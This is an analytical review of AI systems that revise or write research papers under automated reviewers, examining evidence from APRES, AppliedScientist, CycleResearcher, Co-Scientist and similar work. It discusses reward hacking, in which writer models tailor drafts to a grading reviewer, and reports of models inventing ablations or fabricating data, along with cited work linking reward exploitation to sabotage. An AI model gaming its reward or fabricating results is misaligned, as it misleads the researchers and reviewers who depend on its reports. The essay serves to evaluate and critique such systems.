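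When the writer did not see the rubric, the gain for borderline papers fell from 3.33 to 1.24. The rubric was also the measure of success, so the larger gain could come from writing to its criteria and doesn't show that the rubric leads to better papers.

### Human readers prefer the revised versions

The best evidence that text-only revision can help comes from the human test in *APRES*. The readers were machine learning researchers and engineers who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one. Each reader saw an original paper and its revision, without knowing which was which, and chose the higher-quality version. Three readers judged each of the 364 pairs.

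All three preferred the revision in 174 pairs, and two of the three did in another 113. The revision therefore won a majority in 287 pairs, or 79%, the figure in the paper's abstract. It received 813 of the 1,092 individual votes, or 74.5%. The reported 95% interval of 70.1% to 79.0% fits the share of votes, not the majority figure. By either count, the preference is far too strong to be due to chance.

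*APRES* has an advantage over the other studies because people judged whole papers. Their judgments show that at least some of the changes appealed to readers outside the loop. In the essays that Pan and colleagues studied, by contrast, human ratings stayed flat or fell as GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose. The models in *APRES* were newer, and its writer made local edits to finished papers instead of rewriting everything each time.

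A preference between two versions doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. If the revision was slightly smoother, a reader could choose it every time and still give both versions the same score at a conference. Seeing the versions side by side also draws attention to their differences, and the largest differences were in the writing. A conference reviewer would see only one version, among other papers. The readers also weren't asked to check whether the revision still described the original research accurately, so they might have preferred a sentence that was clearer because it left out an awkward qualification.

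The test also didn't compare the system's revisions with any other kind of revision. An ordinary request to improve the writing might have won as many votes as the search for a high rubric score, and cost far less. Zhao and colleagues compared simpler versions of their system only by the rubric. The human votes therefore support careful AI editing, but they don't show that pursuing the rubric score improved the editing.

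### What a clearer paper is worth

Clear writing has value even when the results stay the same. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ryba and colleagues in which readers better understood papers written in a more accessible style and felt more confident about them. If reviewers have misunderstood a sound paper, clearer writing could rightly change the decision. It also helps reviewers find mistakes, so it can make a review more accurate even if it lowers the score.

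The effect on confidence is less welcome when the research is wrong, because readers may trust a flawed argument more when it is easy to follow. Zhao and colleagues also mention research that links shorter titles and simpler abstracts to more citations. These are correlations, and researchers who write simply may also choose better problems, so shortening a title won't necessarily bring a paper more readers.

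An author can get much of the benefit and avoid most of the danger by checking the edits one at a time. This is practical with the find-and-replace format in *APRES*, which shows each change next to the text it replaces. Someone who knows the experiments needs only seconds to reject an edit that invents a comparison or drops a qualification. After a complete rewrite, the author would have to reread the whole paper.

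How much clearer writing helps a conference depends on how many authors use these systems. If only some do, their papers move ahead of equally good ones, and if everyone does, the scores may separate papers less well. The o3 revisions raised the scores of clear rejects by 2.98 points and those of clear accepts by 1.67, narrowing the gap by 1.31 points. This may be partly because papers near the top of the scale have little room to rise. But the research behind the weaker papers has not improved, and as the gap shrinks, noise in the scores will more often put a weak paper ahead of a strong one.

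## Experiments in which the research itself is revised

In a few recent systems, the writer can edit code, run experiments and rewrite the paper around the results, so a revision can improve the evidence as well as the prose. The most detailed test of such a loop used AppliedScientist, which Vats and colleagues built.

### Five rounds on thirty ICLR papers

Vats and colleagues selected 25 papers ICLR had rejected and five borderline papers it had accepted. Twelve of the 30 are about language processing, and the others cover computer vision, graph learning, time series and reinforcement learning. All had public reviews and public code that ran on a single graphics processor with 96 GB of memory. The researchers preferred papers whose human reviewers had given similar scores.

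In each round the writer gets its full history and new comments, including the score of its last draft. It must address every numbered weakness, but it records a weakness as unresolved if only a different central contribution would fix it. The guiding reviewer then reads the new manuscript, searches an index of more than a million preprints, and checks its own statements before finishing the review. The search covers only work published at least three months before the paper's submission. Five rounds on one paper took about nine hours and cost $65, mostly for the writer's model calls, and the whole set cost about $2,000.

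The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the writer revised using the paper's original ICLR reviews in round 1 and the guiding reviewer's comments in rounds 2 to 5. In the second, the writer used the guiding reviewer's comments in every round. In the third, the writer got the same short prompt in every round, with instructions to criticise its own manuscript and list improvements. The guiding reviewer scored every version in all three conditions. The held-out reviewer, the Stanford Reviewer, scored only the versions from the first condition.

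### How good the guiding reviewer is

Before running the loop, Vats and colleagues tested their reviewer on 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the average human score, and it matched the conference's decision on 76.2% of papers. The Stanford Reviewer's figures were 0.51 and 71.1%. When Vats and colleagues ran their reviewer with a different underlying model, its figures fell to 0.48 and 67.2%.

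The correlation is respectable, given how little human reviewers agree. The decision figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of the sampled papers were accepted. Only 50 of the papers came from ICLR 2026, so the model's training data may include reviews of many of the others.

They also had a language model with web search compare reviews in pairs. It preferred their reviewer to the Stanford Reviewer on technical accuracy, depth and the assessment of significance. The two were about even on constructive value, which covers how specific and usable the suggestions are (44.3% of comparisons against 45.7%, with the rest tied). Of the four qualities, constructive value matters most to a writer that has to act on the suggestions.

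### The gains, and which version they describe

In the first condition, the guiding reviewer's average score rose 1.16 points, from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. The Stanford Reviewer's average rose 0.65 points, from 5.50 to 6.15. The number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to all 30 with the guiding reviewer and from 3 to 19 with the Stanford Reviewer. Vats and colleagues conclude that the improvements "reflect genuine gains in paper quality rather than optimization towards a single reviewer".

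Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in the text-only studies, because the researchers chose papers by their human reviews rather than by the guiding reviewer's scores. But reporting each paper's best revision inflates the apparent improvement, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. Vats and colleagues list every score for ten randomly selected papers, so readers can see how much this matters.

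| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding reviewer's average, ten papers | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

For these papers the gain is 1.3 points at the best round and 0.5 at the last. Five of the ten ended higher than they began, four ended level and one ended lower. Four scored at least 6 originally and seven did in the last round, though all ten reached 6 at some point. The ten papers' original and best scores are close to the averages for all 30, so the full set probably has a similar gap between the best round and the last.

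The scores also vary from round to round. One paper's successive versions scored 4, 3, 6, 7 and 6, and another's scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. After allowing for the average change between rounds, the scores for versions of one paper have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If all of that variation were noise, the highest-scoring of five equally good versions would beat their average by about 1.2 points, as much as the whole reported gain. Some of the variation presumably reflects real differences in quality, since a failed experiment or a clumsy rewrite can make a draft worse. An author using the system would still have to decide which draft to submit, and the guiding reviewer's scores would be a poor basis for that decision.

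Vats and colleagues report that the average over all 30 papers rises steadily from round to round, and the selection bonus doesn't affect an average for each round. A half-point change across ten papers has a standard error of nearly 0.4, so those papers alone can't confirm or refute the rise. The separate curves for each research area are harder to interpret because they start from the human reviewers' average for the original paper and continue with the guiding reviewer's scores. For the original versions of the ten papers, the human reviewers' scores averaged 3.9 and the guiding reviewer's averaged 5.3. A curve drawn this way for those papers would rise by 1.1 points in the first round, even though the guiding reviewer's own average fell by 0.3.

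### What the held-out gain can mean

The writer never received the Stanford Reviewer's comments, so the gain of 0.65 in that reviewer's scores is the better evidence. How good it is depends on which reviewer's scores were used to pick the best revision. If the guiding reviewer's scores were used, noise in the Stanford scores didn't affect the choice, and 0.65 is a fair estimate of how much the Stanford Reviewer's assessment improved. If the Stanford scores were used, picking the highest of several noisy scores could account for most of the gain. Vats and colleagues say only that they aggregated both sets of scores in the same way. Two of the ten listed papers have a lower Stanford score at their best revision than at the start (6.8 to 6.5, and 5.6 to 5.4), which suggests that the guiding reviewer's scores were used. This isn't proof, because all five revisions of those papers could have scored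 below the original.

The gain measured by the Stanford Reviewer, 0.65, is 0.51 smaller than the gain measured by the guiding reviewer, but this may be due more to how the two reviewers use their scales than to overoptimisation, in which the writer learns to please the guiding reviewer. The Stanford Reviewer gave six of the ten original papers exactly 5.2, and its scores for the ten have a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with nearly 1.0 for the guiding reviewer. Measured in each reviewer's own standard deviations, the gains are about 1.05 and 1.2, which are nearly the same, although ten papers give only a rough estimate of the spread.

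The held-out gain makes it unlikely that the loop exploited only one reviewer's quirks, but it can't show that the papers got better, since automated reviewers share many preferences. Both reviewers also judge only the manuscript. The guiding reviewer is told in its prompt that it does not audit code because other reviewers handle this, but the loop has no other reviewer. If the writer invented a comparison, as Miyai and colleagues' writer invented ablations, neither score would fall for that reason. The AppliedScientist writer has less need to invent results because it can usually produce real ones, though nine hours on one processor won't be enough for every request.

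The system saves the code and experimental output of every round, so a program or a person could settle the matter by comparing each number in a revised table with the logs. No human reviewer read the revised papers. Two blind readers for each original and two for each revision would give close to an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain, based on the earlier estimate that this takes about 63 readings of each set of versions. The closest existing test is Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which experts rejected both final papers but did not compare them with earlier drafts.

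### Does the reviewer's advice help?

Both conditions with a guiding reviewer ended well above the one with the fixed prompt. The writer had the same tools in all three conditions, so the difference comes from the guidance. The papers that started with automated comments were initially behind those that started with human reviews, but they had almost caught up by the fifth round.

One explanation is that a reviewer who searches the literature and reads the draft afresh finds problems that the writer would miss. Research on other tasks makes this plausible. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that language models are much more likely to revise someone else's answer than their own, a difference that is far smaller in people. It also finds that the models' revisions make answers worse about as often as they make them better. A model that reviews its own draft may therefore change too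 little of what matters.

The other explanation is that the guided writer tailored its papers to the reviewer that graded them. It saw the guiding reviewer's objections and latest score, while the writer with the fixed prompt saw neither, and the same reviewer then graded both. Such feedback can raise that reviewer's scores even if its objections are poor. The Stanford Reviewer could have helped to separate the two explanations, but it didn't score the fixed-prompt versions. If it had found the same advantage for the guided papers, this second explanation would be much weaker. Scoring the saved drafts would have taken little work compared with producing them.

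### Weak execution and weak ideas

Vats and colleagues distinguish execution weaknesses (missing baselines, thin evidence, unsupported claims and unclear writing) from idea weaknesses (doubts about novelty or significance). The system resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85.3%; 95% interval about 79% to 90%) and 2 of 18 idea weaknesses (11.1%; 3% to 33%). Even with so few idea weaknesses, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

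The instructions explain part of the contrast. The writer may not replace the central contribution, which is often the only way to answer the objection that it has already been published. The guiding reviewer is told to prefer specific baselines, ablations and changes of framing to experiments that would take too long. These rules exclude most repairs to the idea and steer the reviewer towards requests the writer can meet, so the result doesn't show whether the same model could find a better idea if allowed to look for one.

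Vats and colleagues also don't explain who decided that a weakness was resolved. They describe novelty objections as persisting until the final round, so a weakness may have counted as resolved when a later review no longer raised it. That would be a lenient test for a reviewer without memory, which writes a new list every time. If it repeated a given point in only 60% of its reviews of an unchanged paper, 40% of the points would seem to be resolved without any edit. Reviewing the unedited originals twice would show how often points disappear this way. Novelty objections would also persist more often because the same search keeps finding the same earlier papers. If the writer itself reported what it had resolved, the 85% figure would be even weaker evidence. The weaknesses also came from the automated reviewer, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the conference reviewers' complaints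 the system addressed.

The ten listed papers contain half of the 150 execution weaknesses and 13 of the 18 idea weaknesses, although they are only a third of the set. Either they are unusual or the totals don't cover all 30 papers. All ten still had at least one unresolved idea weakness, yet all reached a score of 6 or more. Three of them had averaged 2 out of 10 with ICLR's reviewers. The guiding reviewer gave each of those originals a 5 and their best revisions 6, 7 and 7. It evidently lets good execution make up for an unoriginal idea more than those human reviewers did.

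This matters because many papers are rejected for their ideas. Vats and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the criticisms of 500 other rejected ICLR papers. In its classification, 48% of the rejections were due to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If those labels are right, a loop that repaired every execution fault would still leave about half of these papers with a reason for rejection.

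Models sometimes invent the work they cite, so Vats and colleagues checked all 17 novelty objections that remained in the final reviews. Fourteen named earlier work, 23 papers in total. All 23 existed, and the researchers judged that each was relevant and supported the objection. Two of the 14 objections are weaker, because the reviewer had found an earlier preprint of the paper it was reviewing and called the submission incremental over it. The researchers count these two as valid, but most authors would not, since machine-learning researchers routinely post a preprint before a conference decides whether to accept the paper. The check is still reassuring about the other twelve, although the people who built the system carried it out.

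### One revision in detail

An example review in the same paper better shows what the writer can do. The original manuscript, by Gorka Abad and three colleagues, describes backdoor attacks on vision models. An attacker poisons the training data so that a small pattern in the input, the trigger, makes the model produce bad images. The review appears to be of a revised version, with new material that goes well beyond polishing.

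The trigger hides a tenth of the input image, which lowers even an untampered model's performance. The revised paper measures this effect separately from the backdoor's. Adding the trigger lowers image quality, in the standard unit for such comparisons, from 22.76 to 15.84 with a clean model and to 5.37 with a backdoored one. Of the 76.4% total loss, covering part of the image accounts for 30.4 percentage points and the backdoor for 46.0. The revision also adds an experiment on how the attack works and a method for detecting it.

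If the numbers are right, the correction is a useful improvement in quality, because readers learn that the old measure overstated the attack's effect and the paper now makes a smaller claim. The reviewer called the correction the strongest part of the paper. It also noted that the new detector's perfect result came from only 15 test images and asked for tests on the standard datasets. It gave the paper an overall score of 6 and recommended acceptance.

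The example complicates the rule that the central contribution stays fixed. Having found the authors' preprint, the reviewer treats the attack as prior work and the corrected measurement, the explanation and the defence as the new contribution. Under pressure to show novelty, the writer had apparently added a second paper's worth of research to the first. People who know the field would have to judge whether that makes the paper better or just more crowded, and whether the numbers match the code.

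### Economics papers from one model

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies a similar loop to empirical economics, where a writer can't simply generate new data. The system inspects a dataset, proposes questions the data could answer, runs the statistics, writes a paper and reviews it. A person chooses the question and decides at the end whether the paper is fit to publish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the reasoning for every role. When the reviewer asks for another analysis, one agent runs it with ordinary statistical software and another updates the text.

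Twelve of 14 runs produced a finished paper, and the other two stopped when a statistical model failed to converge. A run took under half an hour and cost about a dollar. The reviewer scored each draft on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Mark | First draft | Second draft | Final draft | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
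| Clarity | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

The order of the gains resembles the result from AppliedScientist, with large rises for presentation and method and almost none for novelty. In the first round, the reviewer most often requested robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions (10 of 12 runs). It also requested two changes to the text, a clearer discussion of identification (8 runs) and better descriptions of variables (7 runs). Identification is the economist's term for whether a study's design can separate cause from correlation.

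The mark for data quality should hardly have changed, because the papers used the same surveys from the first draft to the last, but it rose by 0.7. Better descriptions may have reassured the reviewer, in which case the mark partly measures how well the data are described, or the new analyses may have used a cleaner sample. The overall score equalled the average of the other five marks in the first draft but was 0.4 points above it in the final draft. A fixed weighting of the five marks can reproduce the rise in the overall score only if it puts almost all the weight on clarity and data quality.

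In the case study, the system studied whether education narrows the occupational gender gap among rural women in China. The main analysis compared each person with herself in other years of a long-running survey. The reviewer noted that occupation might influence education instead of the reverse, and it requested more analyses and a clearer statement of the assumptions. Over three revisions, the paper grew by 31% and its score for identification rose from 3.2 to 5.8. Yet few adults gain schooling between survey rounds, so this comparison depends on an unusual minority, a problem that extra checks on the same people can reveal but can't remove.

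Nobody outside the loop judged the revisions. Two researchers checked the proposed questions but did not score the drafts. They found 87% of the questions feasible when the system had inspected the dataset first, compared with 41% when it had not. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the same model writes and reviews, and that human reviewers or a different model would give stronger evidence. The reviewer's score also determines when revision stops, so a high score given by chance can end the process and become the final score.

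The extra analyses also create a risk of selective reporting. Zhu and Wang warn that researchers who can easily test dozens of questions with such a system may report only those with significant results. A revision loop can do the same within one paper by trying several specifications and featuring the one the reviewer rates highest. The system logs every intermediate result, so someone could check for this. Zhu and Wang don't report how often the added analyses weakened or overturned the main estimate, which would be more informative than the rise from 4.8 to 6.3.

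### AI revisions against the authors' own

Another benchmark, ReviseBench, compares AI revisions with the authors' own. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built it from real papers and their reviews in *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* A model must understand the paper, run the experiments the reviewers' comments call for, and produce a new version. According to Vats and colleagues, the model may edit the repository and run code, but it works from a fixed set of human criticisms and gets no second review. The evaluation compares versions in pairs and uses as its standard the camera-ready version, the final text that authors prepare after acceptance.

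The best models won fewer than 10% of comparisons with the human experts. Luo and colleagues describe three common failures. Some revisions made only small changes, some were unprofessional, and some may have contained fabricated data.

This result is compatible with the gains that AppliedScientist reports, because the comparison is with a much better paper. A revision can improve on the original and still lose to the authors' version nearly every time. The authors had designed the experiments, probably knew which ones had already failed, and could use more than one processor. Camera-ready versions also exist only for accepted papers, which needed less repair than most of the AppliedScientist papers, which had been rejected. The model also had only one round, so it couldn't correct its own mistakes. Still, given this result, a score of 6 or 7 from the guiding reviewer is not evidence that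 a revision is as good as a competent author's.

The reports of possible fabrication are more worrying, because these models could run experiments. Access to code removes one reason to invent results, but others remain, such as an experiment that crashes or takes too long.

*RECODE-H* contains 102 programming tasks from research papers and their repositories, and checks the model's work with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the correct one. The model gets feedback over several turns, at five levels of detail. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other leading models did substantially better with richer feedback, although complex research code remained difficult. A persuasive comment in the code can't make a failing test pass, so the improvement is good evidence that detailed criticism helps a model do the technical part of a revision. But the tests require somebody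 to already know what the code should do, and they don't measure whether an experiment was worth running or whether the paper describes it fairly.

### Platforms where AI authors resubmit

Two platforms use the review-and-revision loop to publish research. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform of the same name where AI systems submit proposals and papers, receive automated reviews, revise and resubmit. The platform publishes a submission if at least three of five language models vote to accept it, and it holds papers to roughly the standard of a workshop. If each model independently had a 40% chance of accepting a certain paper on each attempt, the paper would pass the vote 32% of the time, and an author who resubmitted it unchanged would have a 68% chance of getting it accepted within three attempts.

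Zhang and colleagues conclude that the process significantly enhances the quality of AI-generated work. Besides scoring drafts, their system can compare a revision directly with the earlier version, which suits the question better than scoring the two separately. When they tested whether the system can tell better work from worse, they either randomised the order of the two texts or averaged the results from both orders, so that position would not decide the result. But the test for papers used accepted and rejected ICLR submissions and left out those with an average score between 5 and 6, so its pairs were much easier to tell apart than two drafts of one paper.

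*AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other platform and compares its automated scores with human decisions. A conference about AI scientists used the platform and received 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written papers. Three automated reviewers scored each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 31.7% of the AI-generated papers and 50% of the human-written ones. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.43 with those decisions and an AUC of 0.78. Both figures would be too high if the experts saw the scores before deciding. The automated reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower average scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers, so these results show no sign that they favoured machine-written text.

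Reviews arrived in about ten hours, and authors submitted new versions of roughly a fifth of the papers before the deadline. The new versions had a higher median score, which Pan, Lu and colleagues describe as quality evolution. Their evidence is again the automated score, and no unedited papers were scored twice for comparison. Authors who had just received a low score also had the most reason to revise, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. The human decisions could be used to test the claim. If revision improved the papers, the experts should have accepted a larger share of the revised papers than of the unrevised ones that started with the same automated score. With only about 22 revised papers, that comparison could detect only a large effect.

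## Selecting drafts and training writers on reviewer scores

An author who revises a paper five times gives the guiding reviewer five chances to overrate it. A system that selects among drafts may give the reviewer a hundred chances, because drafts are easy to generate, and then keep the one with the highest score. Training the writer on reviewer scores has a more lasting effect, because the writer also applies the reviewer's preferences to papers the reviewer never reviews. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward hacking both during training and afterwards, when a model with fixed weights adapts its output to feedback.

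Selection and training are vulnerable to different errors. Selection favours drafts that scored well by chance, as in the earlier best-of-five example, and the best-round scores that Vats and colleagues report have the same weakness. In training, much of the noise cancels out because it favours a feature in one comparison and counts against it in another, but a consistent bias remains. If a reviewer adds a tenth of a point for confident wording, training on thousands of scores can teach the writer to use it, even though nobody would notice the difference in a single score.

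### How CycleResearcher learns from a reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a writer on the scores of an automated reviewer. They first trained the reviewer, CycleReviewer, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. It simulates several reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and then a senior reviewer who gives a decision. The writer's reward is the average of the simulated overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

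On a separate set of ICLR 2024 papers, CycleReviewer agreed with the conference's decision 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers. Its average error in predicting the other reviewers' mean score was 0.92 points, against 1.16 for a human reviewer. That is 21% lower, although the abstract gives 26.89%. The agreement with decisions is better evidence that CycleReviewer can tell papers apart than the lower error is, because if two reviewers' scores correlate below 0.5, giving every paper the average score also produces a smaller squared error than a typical reviewer does.

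The writer, CycleResearcher, comes in versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues first trained it on 12,696 accepted machine-learning papers. Given a list of references with their abstracts, it alternates between outlining and writing until it has a complete paper. It runs no experiments. Weng and colleagues state openly that they had it make up the results to speed up training. For one example paper in the appendix, a separate system ran the experiments CycleResearcher had planned, which took about six hours and cost about $20.

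For the next stage, the team collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent preprints. CycleResearcher wrote three papers from each list, and CycleReviewer scored them. The team paired the highest-scoring paper, as the preferred example, with the lowest-scoring one, as the rejected example. They trained CycleResearcher on these pairs and used the new version to write the next round's papers. Each round used a third of the data.

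The training method, SimPO, compares how probable the writer finds the two papers. Let π(y) be the probability it assigns to paper y, given the references, and |y| the paper's length in tokens, the word fragments a model processes. With r(y) = (β / |y|) ln π(y), the loss for a preferred paper y_w and a rejected paper y_l is

L = −ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − γ) − λ ln π(y_w)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, γ and λ are constants. Minimising the first term makes the preferred paper more probable per token than the rejected one, with γ as the target margin. The second term keeps the preferred paper's own probability high, so that training can't minimise the loss just by making the rejected paper very improbable.

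The formula doesn't use the size of the score difference, so a pair whose scores differ by chance counts as much as one whose papers differ in quality. Three equally good papers would still produce a pair. If the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score would exceed the lowest by 0.85 points on average.

### Simulated scores against human scores

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
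|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 (ICLR 2024) |
| All ICLR 2024 submissions | Not given | 5.5 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | Not given |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher-12B, unselected | 5.36 | Not given |
| CycleResearcher-12B, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

Training on the reviewer's scores contributed little to these results. The 12-billion-parameter writer averaged 5.12 without this training, 5.21 with training but no repeated rounds, and 5.36 with the full procedure, a total gain of 0.24. Selecting the best of 100 drafts added another 1.66 points and raised the average far above that of accepted papers.

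The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of only 0.66 points among the drafts' scores would produce the whole selection gain. Weng and colleagues don't report how much the scores would change if CycleReviewer scored the same drafts again, so we can't tell from its scores how much better the selected papers were.

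For the human evaluation, three experts in language processing each read ten papers by CycleResearcher-12B, chosen through best-of-100 selection, and ten by The AI Scientist, all matched to their interests. The experts saw only the main text, without author information, and followed ICLR's guidelines. They gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 4.8 and The AI Scientist's 3.6, and also rated CycleResearcher's papers higher on soundness, presentation and contribution.

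The 4.8 should be compared with 7.02, a gap of about 2.2 points, and not with the abstract's simulated score of 5.36, which describes unselected papers. The gap is approximate because Weng and colleagues don't give the simulated scores of the papers that the experts read.

The experts may have been stricter than CycleReviewer in general. But for The AI Scientist's papers, which CycleReviewer had not selected, their average score was only 0.7 points below CycleReviewer's. If CycleReviewer and the experts scored comparable sets of those papers, strictness of that size would leave unexplained about 1.5 points of the gap between their scores for CycleResearcher's papers. CycleReviewer scored CycleResearcher's selected papers 2.7 points above The AI Scientist's, while the experts scored them 1.2 points above. The experts scored no human-written papers, so their 4.8 average isn't directly comparable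 with ICLR's averages.

The experts therefore confirmed that CycleResearcher's papers were better than The AI Scientist's, but by less than half the margin. They didn't read any unselected drafts or any papers from the writer before preference training, so the evaluation can't show whether selecting or training on CycleReviewer's scores improved the papers, or whether CycleResearcher's lead came from its initial training on accepted papers. The papers they judged also contained invented results.

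### A second reviewer from the same model

To test whether the writer had learned to exploit CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues trained a second reviewer on the ICLR data they had kept for testing. It gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from the original reviewer. They concluded that the writer had learned "genuine research capabilities rather than merely exploiting specific reward patterns".

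The second reviewer started from the same Mistral model as CycleReviewer and was trained on reviews from the same conference and year, so it could easily share CycleReviewer's preferences. The comparison also lacks a baseline. Preference training had raised the score CycleReviewer gave by 0.24, so the second reviewer should have scored papers from before and after that training. Weng and colleagues report only its score for the later papers, 5.29. A score of 5.05 for the earlier papers would mean the whole gain carried over, while 5.29 would mean none of it did.

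In a comparison by Miyai and colleagues, DeepReviewer, a more independent judge than CycleReviewer, also scored CycleResearcher's papers above those from the first version of The AI Scientist. The margin was 0.6 points, compared with 1.05 when CycleReviewer scored unselected papers, though the two comparisons may not have used the same papers.

### Hypotheses in a tournament

A system can also select drafts by comparing them directly, without scoring each one. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that run on Gemini models, does this with research hypotheses and proposals instead of finished papers. Gottweis and colleagues described it in *Nature* in May 2026, and they intend it to work with researchers, with a scientist always involved, according to Nature Asia (2026).

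Some of the agents propose hypotheses, and a ranking agent compares these in pairs in a tournament. For leading hypotheses, it simulates a debate of several turns before choosing a winner. It compares weaker ones in a single step to save computation. Other agents refine and combine the leading hypotheses, and the resulting hypotheses enter the tournament too.

The results of the matches determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a system that originated in chess. In the form given in *SciArena* (2025), a paper about a platform for comparing models on scientific questions, the probability that i beats j is

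P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

where R_i and R_j are their ratings. After the match, i's new rating is R_i + K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change. Two hypotheses with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, and one that leads by 200 points has a 76% chance. If K is 32, the leader gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing. The order of the matches also affects the final ratings.

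A hypothesis's Elo rating can rise because it wins more matches against others in the pool, even if it isn't a better hypothesis. Suppose that all the hypotheses are equally good and the judge picks winners at random. With K at 32, the ratings would settle to a standard deviation of about 54 points. The highest-rated of 10 hypotheses would be about 83 points above average, and the highest-rated of 100 about 135. Growing the pool from 10 to 100 would therefore raise the top rating by about 50 points without any improvement in the hypotheses.

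The Co-Scientist team checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. This is evidence that the judge isn't choosing at random. But the judge may know or be able to work out the answers to these questions, whereas nobody yet knows whether a new hypothesis is true.

Experts also compared Co-Scientist's proposals with those of other models on 11 research goals and preferred Co-Scientist's on average. This supports the system as a whole, but to test whether rising ratings reflect better hypotheses, experts would need to compare early and late hypotheses from the same run.

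Laboratory experiments provided stronger support for particular hypotheses. Some of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory, and some of its proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis showed promise in small lab-grown models of liver tissue. These results show that the system can produce useful hypotheses with experts' help. To learn whether higher-rated hypotheses succeed more often, researchers would have to test both high-rated and low-rated ones.

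HypoAgents, the system in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025), has a language model compare each round's hypotheses with a fixed reference, the abstract of a real published paper on the same question. The developers track the difference between the hypotheses' average rating and the abstract's. This measures progress better than the top rating, which can rise just because there are more hypotheses. The language model may still prefer machine-written text to a human abstract. HypoAgents also tracks how uncertain the system is about its hypotheses, but a system can become more certain of a wrong hypothesis.

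### Training models to propose ideas

Reinforcement learning can use a judge's verdict on a research idea as the reward, before any paper is written. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trains a model to propose ideas for a given research question, with several agents acting as the judge. The researchers read the model's output during training and found "numerous forms of reward hacking".

They also assembled a fixed set of 177 examples from several training runs, each with a question, an abstract and a generated idea. They used experts' annotations of these examples to measure their refinements. Because the examples come from the model's output, they can include tricks it has learned, which a set of human papers would not. A later version of the model could still learn a trick that doesn't appear in any of the 177 examples.

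*Debate as Reward* points to recent progress with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for the same prompt and scores each relative to the group. In the standard version, output i with reward rᵢ gets the training signal

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Subtracting the mean removes the effect of a judge that is harsh or lenient towards everything. But when the ideas are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny differences in reward, so a judge's slight preference for one idea's wording can become a strong training signal.

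*DeepInnovator* (2026) separates the model that comments on an idea from the model that rewards it. A comment might be, for example, that earlier work has already solved the problem. The researcher model revises the idea, and the reward model assesses whether the revision is an improvement. The paper argues that the researcher model can't raise its reward by echoing the comments or padding its answer, because the comment model plays no part in the reward.

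This removes one direct route to a higher score, but the reward model may have similar preferences, including for the same phrases. It also isn't a held-out reviewer, because its judgments shape the training even though the researcher model doesn't receive its comments. Only a judge outside both parts could show whether the separation prevents reward hacking.

The effects of such training may extend beyond the task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models that learned to exploit rewards went on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage.

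### Averaging reviewers and retraining them

Weng and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of reviewers to make exploitation harder, but they didn't test one. CycleReviewer simulates a group of reviewers, but this doesn't make exploitation harder because the same model produces every opinion.

Averaging four scores with independent errors would halve the score gain from picking the highest-scoring of several equally good drafts, and reporting a new score for the chosen draft would remove that gain from the result. Neither step removes a bias that all the reviewers share. Even the panel from three model families in Zhou's experiment had such a bias.

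Another option is to add more criteria to the reward. Wu and colleagues describe Remor, which trains a model to write reviews and rewards it for a combination of qualities, including criticism, relevance and useful suggestions. This should make it harder for shallow reviews to earn a high reward. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each added component gives the model something new to exploit.

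Weng and colleagues also see a risk in updating the writer while CycleReviewer stays the same. They plan to update both together but haven't tested this. If CycleReviewer labels the new drafts itself, the updated version will inherit its mistakes, so retraining would need new human judgements.

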